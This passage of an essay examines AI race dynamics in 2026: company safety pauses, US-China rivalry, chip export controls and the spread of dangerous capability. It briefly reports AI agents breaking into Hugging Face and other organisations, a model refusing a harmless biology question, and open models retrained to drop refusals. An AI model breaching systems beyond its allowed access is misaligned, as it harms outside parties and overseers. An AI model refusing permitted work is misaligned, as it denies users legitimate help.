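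Other companies have made similar changes. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent policy, to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than that competitor. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had cut some testers' time with new models from months to days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Shorter testing is more direct evidence of a trade-off between speed and safety than a revised policy is, but the anonymous accounts don't establish whether OpenAI missed anything as a result.

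### When competition raises standards

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also make companies safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

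The best evidence for this is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. But if companies copy each other's standards, they may also copy a retreat from them, as thezvi feared when Anthropic changed its policy. Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' practices but also accelerates the whole field. In a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.

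Some safety work hardly slows a company down. In October 2026, Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, nearly three months before its target date, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. The work is still useful, but it cannot show whether the company would hold back a model to stay safe, so pauses are a better test.

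### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead. GPT-5.5 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's index in April, which is consistent with his account, but the index doesn't show how Mythos would have scored.

OpenAI paused training after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI announced one training pause in August and another in September, then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training in August, after its own models had breached other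 organisations during tests.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

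| Action in 2026 | Taken alone? | After an incident? | Apparent cost to the company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | Yes | None named | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| OpenAI pauses training, July to September | Yes | Yes | Lost training time; effect on its position unclear |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training, August | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
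| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Yes | After safety problems in internal tests | A planned release |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | Yes | No, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, partly offset |

In each of these cases, a company stopped something without waiting for its rivals, which contradicts the simplest version of the claim that companies in competition cannot stop alone. But the pauses were short or partial, and most followed an event that had already shown the danger. Pausing after an accident is better than carrying on, but it would not help if the first accident were catastrophic.

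Anthropic's November delay is the strongest counterexample to the view that competition always overrides safety. Its policy does not seem to have required a delay when rivals were so close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also most of the seven weeks for which the median model leads Epoch AI's index. But Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. Moving staff may slow Anthropic more than the delay itself, since dozens of engineers had already gone to safety work indefinitely.

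Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when the new model is safe enough to train. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because the prospectus mentioned one of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Even so, a competitor deciding whether to slow down would want better evidence than Anthropic's word.

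Anthropic has also restricted its own use of new models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained model to research future ones. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, but it exempts safety research, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. Amodei wants lawmakers to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on everyone. The difference roughly shows how much more caution he would accept if his rivals had to follow the same rule.

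### Attempts to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to deliberately control the pace of AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the writer thezvi counts 1,224 signatories and reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow it.

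The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists the objections that followed. Critics accused the companies of seeking rules that would favour them, of virtue signalling, and of naivety about China. They also asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. A company acting alone can reasonably answer that it faces a prisoner's dilemma. That answer is less convincing when the leading companies endorse the same letter, since they could at least begin with an agreement among themselves, though competition law and less cautious rivals would complicate it.

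The letter gave companies some evidence that their rivals were willing to slow down, which players in an assurance game need. The evidence is weak, however, because signing required little sacrifice and the letter did not bind anyone to a date.

In September, Amodei proposed a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of development together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes this as a rare moment of agreement but notes that other forces still favoured acceleration.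 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for instance, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise to police their own systems. Amodei says it recommends industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord covers more companies than any of the individual pauses, but it has no legal force, so a company under pressure could abandon it much as Anthropic abandoned its original pause commitment.

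Amodei's November essay went further and proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally. The law would also let regulators block models that failed independent tests, and it would limit recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

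UA.News reports that a few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far an AI system could exceed human intelligence. Such limits might eventually do more than a six-week delay, but the proposal did not commit OpenAI to a matching delay. By early December, the two companies agreed much more on the need to slow down than on what either would give up to do so.

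### What experts expect and companies disclose

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks from AI. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their ratings in later rounds. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

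The experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by late 2030 at 16.6 per cent if organisations took no new measures against AI risks, and between 5 and 10 per cent if governments and companies took pragmatic measures. The estimate for dangerous capabilities stayed above 10 per cent in both cases, which suggests that the experts thought competition was easier to manage than the capabilities.

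The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 16.6 per cent figure runs from 12.0 to 21.6 per cent. This interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so individual experts may have disagreed much more widely. Across the 24 risks, the panel gave substantial probability to both moderate harm and catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the experts were unsure how bad the harm would be rather than whether it would happen.

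In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, and losses of that size would fall far short of the Hell scenario. Because the study defines competitive dynamics as a race that raises the risk of releasing unsafe systems, the experts were judging how much harm such a race might do. Their ratings therefore cannot confirm that competition makes companies less careful.

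*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026) found that almost no large company acknowledged competitive dynamics as an AI risk. The study examined 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900. Of the top 100, 32 per cent did not acknowledge any AI risk, and the estimate for the top 1,000 was 62 per cent. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

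Most of these companies do not build advanced AI, so it is unsurprising that they do not discuss a race to build it. The sample omits several leading developers because they were not publicly listed when the researchers drew it. A company may also recognise a risk without publishing it. Legal duties to investors may lead companies to disclose such risks, since Anthropic had to explain in its prospectus how safety might affect its competitive position before it could sell shares.

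### Other reasons for caution and carelessness

Companies can weaken safety for reasons other than competition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes race dynamics from corporate indifference, in which a company accepts known risks because it is profitable. OpenAI's provision about competitors and Anthropic's appendix are better evidence of the effect of competition than poor safety practices would be, because both explicitly make precautions depend on what rivals do.

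The reasons for the pauses are harder to separate. The risk of lawsuits and official investigations could explain why companies stopped work after their systems had broken into other organisations. It explains the November delay less well if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it.

Public anger is a plausible motive for Anthropic's training delay, but the most visible protest came too late to have caused it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, a few days after a coalition had declared the company unsafe. Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, more than three weeks before the protest. Earlier criticism, including from safety researchers who had broken with the company, may still have influenced the decision.

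Publicity probably affected how Anthropic presented the delay. The prospectus listed it among the risks to investors, but once the shares were trading, Anthropic presented it as evidence of responsible leadership. The company may still have had good reasons for the delay. The shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the essay was published, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. If investors reward caution, or at least do not punish it, the trade-off is weaker than the prospectus implies.

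Commercial interest is the simplest explanation for some of the work. Anthropic spent part of the delay protecting its model weights, the learned values that make a model work, and it also plans to protect its research methods. Stolen weights could help a competitor as well as an attacker, so any company in this race has a reason to guard them. Customers who trust a supplier with confidential data would also want good security.

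The delay would be stronger evidence of restraint if Anthropic maintained it for alignment alone while a rival moved ahead. Amodei has said he may extend it beyond January, so a major release by a competitor around then would make it much easier to see what Anthropic loses by waiting.

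## Whether the United States and China are racing

American companies and officials often share Amodei's worry that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first, and they usually mean China. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that Washington leaves the race among its own companies unregulated largely because of the rivalry with China. He concludes that nobody can control the companies' race until the two governments reach an agreement. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether China is racing too.

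### Three contests with one name

People use "the AI race" for at least three contests, and a country can take part in one without taking part in the others.

In the race to superintelligence, each side tries to build it first. Most people who expect such a race also expect an intermediate stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), when AI would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The race to superintelligence matches the formal models most closely, because it might have a finish line and the winner might take everything.

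Countries also compete to spread AI through their economies. A country that equips its factories and hospitals five years late will be poorer than it could have been, but it has not lost for good, and both sides can gain at once. Caution is also less of a disadvantage in this competition, since businesses are slow to adopt systems that fail in front of customers.

In the military contest, one side's gain is the other's loss, but it need not have a winner either. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes military AI as a build-up of dangerous capabilities with no fixed endpoint. It adds that any lead is hard to keep because knowledge about AI leaks quickly.

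The Hell scenario depends mainly on the race to superintelligence and the military contest. Evidence that China wants AI in every factory is of little use in judging either.

### What the two governments say they want

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the AI Race". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the plan's opening claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan's measures include removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster and getting government departments, above all the Department of Defense, to buy more AI.

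Officials mostly used "dominance" to mean adoption. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that America wins if the world runs on American technology instead of China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. The Biden administration had talked less loudly about winning but worried more about AGI, and some of its advisers believed that the first country to reach it would gain lasting dominance. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official advisory body, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2025) noted soon afterwards in *The Manhattan Trap* that the proposal had not influenced American military or industrial policy much.

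China announced in 2017 that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Its more recent AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, is about using AI across industries and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The country's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which transformed economies without giving one country control of the world.

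Officially, both governments are competing to spread AI, and neither has committed to building superintelligence first. Both are also pursuing military uses of AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries.

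Public plans are better evidence about some aims than others. A government that wants thousands of local officials and firms to adopt AI has to tell them so, but it can keep a weapons project secret. The Soviet Union, for example, signed a treaty against biological weapons while expanding its own programme.

### Three ways a race could go wrong

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States would be unwise to provoke a race to superintelligence even if it cared only about its own interests.

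At most one side can win a race between the United States and China, and it might not be the United States. Officials who think second place would be a disaster therefore have a reason not to start the race.

A race could also cause a war, which might turn nuclear. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think, so a government that feared falling behind might hand launch decisions to a machine. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments could both go to war expecting to win. If one side seemed about to gain a decisive lead, the other might strike first. The two countries already risk a conflict over Taiwan, which supplies much of the world's advanced chips.

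Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt the last route, a deliberate first strike. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop the rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence may be less likely to strike, but they will also neglect the danger of losing control of it.

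Their remaining risk is loss of control over AI systems, the one they think analysts of international relations have overlooked. A race would leave less time for alignment research, draw money and people away from it, encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Developers would also disagree about what is safe, and the most optimistic might go ahead while the others waited. If ten developers each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 40 per cent.

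Supporters of racing can answer that a country in the lead has room to be cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to get safety right. This is consistent with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan works only if China does not attack in the meantime, and if China then accepts American terms or the United States can disarm it without intolerable losses. Washington would also have to use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in that. Their reply shows that a lead is not enough by itself, though it does not refute the argument for every possible government.

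Katzke and Futerman see a more basic problem with racing. The main argument for it is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, the other side has an equally strong reason to sabotage the project or go to war to stop it. If it is false, a country can survive coming second and has much less reason to take large risks to be first.

### Whether the race is partly a story

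Rendall and colleagues conclude that so far "only Washington appears to be promulgating" the idea of a race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they say China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that even the United States has not raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

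They contrast this with the view of Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on wars between rising and established powers. Allison describes AI as central to "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", a reference to Thucydides, the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. He thinks the United States can compete and win.

There is good evidence of some kind of intense rivalry. China has publicly set a target of leading in AI, its army wants the technology, and its government retaliates in trade disputes over technology. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites reports that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons and that the Bank of China announced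 a trillion-yuan investment. All of this could be true without a race to superintelligence, but a government that wanted one could start with these companies and this money.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes that such a race exists. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He also wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI".

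His most specific evidence appears in a Transformer article that draws on a study he co-wrote. The article reports no concerted effort by the Chinese government to bring computing power under central control, a step it describes as necessary for a serious state project to build AGI. It also compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, because Zhipu is only one company and not China's largest, but Chinese spending on the most advanced systems does seem to be much lower.

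The rest of his case concerns who benefits from the story of a race. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. Politicians of both parties have also adopted the story. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator promising to beat China at a 2025 hearing, where Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

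People with an interest in claiming that there is a race may still be right. Disproving the missile gap took satellite photographs, and nobody has comparable evidence of China's intentions. The sceptics' sources are also less independent of one another than they seem, since Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work and one of his co-authors wrote the Transformer article.

A defender of Allison's view could also argue that China's low spending may reflect a lack of means rather than a lack of interest in racing. China has fewer advanced chips and less capital than the United States, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths. If China lacks only the means, a better supply of chips might lead it to race.

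Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, raises a different objection that would hold even if both countries were racing as hard as they could. In an arms race, she wrote in Time (2023), a party can in principle get ahead and win. With AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so rushing can be the losing move. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026), she admits that her argument sounds like pointing at champions playing furious chess and denying that they are in a tournament, but she argues that people can race without being in a situation that rewards racing. In terms of the two-player game, Grace questions the payoffs, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh questions whether the other player has chosen to race.

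Grace's objection is strong if the danger is high and both sides know it. But, as the game showed, a government may still race if it expects its rival to go ahead. She has to show that restraint by one side either lowers the danger by itself or makes the other side more likely to hold back.

The essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks supporters of racing what they would do after winning. If America reached AGI a year or two before China and then stood by, China would catch up. To make the victory last, America would have to use its lead to stop China, by force or by threats. Someone who expects AI to improve itself very quickly could answer that one year would be enough to get permanently ahead. The disagreement about racing is largely about how much a short lead is worth, which nobody has been able to test.

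### Chips and the gap between models

Export controls are the main way the United States has tried to slow China. Training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and the best of these depend on American technology. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The aim was to keep China behind at the frontier, so the policy makes most sense if there is a race to superintelligence.

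The Trump administration has been less consistent. Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia argued that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to develop its own, which makes sense if winning means selling the technology everyone uses. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best.

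The administration moved in the other direction on 16 November 2026, when it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies headquartered outside the United States now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. China threatened countermeasures. Trump suggested in an interview that China might be able to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

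Few Chinese companies have taken up the offer of H200s. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of orders and attributed it to Chinese efforts to develop competing chips. A country desperate to reach superintelligence first would probably buy every good chip it could get, so the low orders are some evidence against a Chinese sprint. But Bessent was defending the sales policy, and Washington would hardly have needed the November rule if Chinese companies did not want American computing power. China may prefer a slower start to depending on a supplier that can cut it off.

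Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports his judgement but doesn't measure the gap in months or test scores. Such a measurement would cover only released models. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months in 2026, so a comparison of public models during that time would have understated the American lead. A Chinese laboratory could also be holding back a model.

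The effect of export controls on safety depends partly on the size of the gap. A bigger lead may make the leader more careful, but in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a hostile rival that is only a little behind may cut corners on safety. If McGuire is right, China is close enough for this to apply, and controls that slow China without putting it out of contention could make it less careful.

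Chip controls also have less effect in the other contests. A factory can use a good, cheap model without the chips used to train the world's best one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

### The dialogue and its first results

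Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites interviews with former American officials, who said such talks could show Washington how far Chinese AI had advanced and where it was vulnerable. This may be the best argument for the talks, because governments made their worst mistakes in earlier races when they could not see their rivals' work.

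At their next summit, in Washington in September, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular exchanges on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised a meeting by November. Trump said Xi liked the new name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it continued to use "artificial intelligence".

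The incident channel will need reporting rules as well as a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. One likely reason to use the channel is that an AI agent from one country has broken into computers in the other. A warning could keep the victim from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would reduce the risk of war even if neither side slowed down.

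Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But news reports of the Shenzhen summit nine days later describe a conversation between the leaders, not a working session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange took place as announced. The known result is an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent described this understanding on television, and VOA notes that it appears in no written statement. China's account, summarised in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, includes a general pledge of greater cooperation on AI.

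An unwritten understanding about "major military actions" is easy to break and hard to verify. It also doesn't restrict the race to superintelligence, because a company can train a more powerful model without giving it control of missiles.

Trump has been reluctant to go further. In September he resisted new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though Fox News reported that he had also said both he and Xi wanted regulations. He seems willing to limit particular uses of AI but not the speed of its development. McGuire thinks that, given their relations, the two countries may not be able to achieve much more than the modest results of the September summit.

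### How a mistaken belief could start a real race

A race to superintelligence between the two governments could begin even if China had no wish for one:

1. American companies or officials say that China is racing. Some believe it and some find it useful, and nobody can check.
2. The government responds by removing rules, supporting its own developers and cutting off China's chips.
3. Chinese officials see this and conclude that the United States expects AI to bring a decisive advantage. Colleagues who favour caution lose influence.
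4. China puts more money into advanced AI, makes its own chips and tells outsiders less about its work.
5. American officials see the spending and the secrecy, and take both as proof that they were right all along.

This can happen even if everyone is honest and rational. As in the assurance game, each government only has to become less confident that the other will hold back. Afterwards it is hard to show that the original belief was false, because it has since become true. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, warned that talk of "us versus them" would give China a reason to join in.

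There are faint signs of the third and fourth steps. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 said that the first line of the American Action Plan made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, which Transformer reports second-hand. China's preference for its own chips fits the fourth step, although the country had economic reasons to want a chip industry before anyone talked about superintelligence.

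Better evidence would come from actions that make sense only in a race to superintelligence.

| What to watch | If China is racing | If it is not | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The state gathers the best chips into a few projects | Chips stay with many companies and uses | No concerted move to centralise, according to Transformer |
| Foreign chips | Companies buy all they can | Buyers weigh cost and dependence | Few H200 orders, but demand for computing power abroad |
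| Secrecy | Leading laboratories stop publishing | They go on releasing models | Reported travel warnings, but many open models |
| Response to American progress | Spending follows the rival's pace | Spending follows China's own plans | Unclear |

China's response to American progress is the most informative of these and the hardest to observe. China could spend heavily for its own reasons, but only a competitor would speed up or slow down because the United States did. The American pauses of 2026 were too short to show whether China would slow down too. A longer pause would be a better test, but people who believe the two countries are racing will think it too risky.

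The same tests give a mixed result for the United States. A government set on reaching superintelligence first would not sell H200s to its rival. But American companies are trying to beat one another, and the passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the existing race to AGI as mainly among companies based in the United States.

If China is not racing, those companies would lose less by slowing down than their leaders often claim. They would still lose something, because a country good at copying and applying other people's inventions can follow closely without trying to be first. China would then be a reason to protect the most advanced models from theft, but a much weaker reason to rush to build the next one.

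## How dangerous capability spreads to companies, groups and individuals

Others besides China can follow closely behind the leading AI companies. Copying a technology usually costs less than inventing it, so an ability that only three or four companies have this year may soon be available to thousands of people. Joy and Garreau both worried about who some of those people might be.

A nonstate actor is any party other than a government, such as a company, an armed group or an individual. Companies do most of the competing. They want customers, and a catastrophe would ruin them too. Armed groups and lone attackers seldom invent anything, but they can use technology that companies and universities have made cheap, published, given away or failed to protect. They are also harder to deter than governments because they may have no territory to lose and may not care whether they survive.

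### How competition speeds the spread

Companies cut prices to win customers, which also makes their products cheaper for anyone who wants to misuse them. Researchers publish quickly because the credit goes to whoever publishes first. A company in a hurry may neglect security, and theft can then save a lagging competitor years of work, though sometimes less than people assume. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, but Bostrom, citing the historian David Holloway, thinks that without those secrets the Soviet Union would still have built its bomb within another year or two.

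Dangerous capability spreads most widely through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that has fallen behind has a commercial reason to release one, since a free model attracts developers and takes business from the leader. The company cannot recall the model afterwards, and users can retrain it to answer questions it was meant to refuse.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is the same for dangerous abilities, keeping a risky model behind safeguards delays their spread by only about four months. The delay may be longer, because companies sometimes wait before releasing their best models. The largest open models also need expensive hardware, so most people rent access from a hosting company, which could screen its customers.

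Later evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher put one routine question about laboratory methods to several models in September, and an expert colleague graded the answers. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85 per cent at their maximum effort settings, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75 per cent at a high setting. Kimi K3 also scored 75 per cent at its high setting, so the difference may be due to the effort settings rather than the models' ability. DeepSeek's answer cost 5 cents and Opus 5's cost $2.15.

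One question is not enough to rank the models. But Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 refused this harmless question on biosecurity grounds, and the researcher got a good answer elsewhere for almost nothing. A company with strict safeguards may therefore lose legitimate customers to less careful rivals without keeping the information from anyone.

### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Nuclear bombs required rare materials. Joy feared what would happen once weapons no longer did, and he called it "knowledge-enabled mass destruction," by analogy with weapons of mass destruction.

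Joy was thinking partly of *The White Plague*, a novel by Frank Herbert in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, takes revenge by releasing a new disease. Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people in a 17-year campaign. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

When Joy wrote this in 2000, acquiring the relevant knowledge took years of training. An AI model might now provide some of it on request, which strengthens his argument but does not show that knowledge alone is enough.

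### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than care.

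Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines a world in which it required only glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would then have wanted to keep his discovery secret. But to persuade colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea further. If the government had closed physics departments, students would have tried to guess the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway.

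The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

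- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

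Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and different actors cause the disaster in each.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the disaster | Why it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Nuclear weapons that are easy to make | Armed groups and individuals | So many people have the means that some will want to use them |
| Type-2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | States and other powerful actors | They gain by doing something destructive, or fear what happens if they wait |
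| Type-2b | Much worse global warming | Very large numbers of ordinary people and companies | Each does slight damage for ordinary reasons |
| Type-0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Developers who mean no harm | Nobody foresees a hidden danger |

Type-1 corresponds to Garreau's fear of technology in the hands of psychopaths, and Type-2a to the version of the Hell scenario with competing nations. Type-2a also fits companies in a dangerous race, because the harm can be a risk that nobody wants. Bostrom imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project learning that a nuclear test had a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would take ten more years. They might have gone ahead with the test because they feared that Hitler would.

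A technology can create a Type-1 vulnerability without being very easy to use. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if a team of five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year. But if the same team could use that year to make a biological weapon capable of killing billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one success would be enough to end it.

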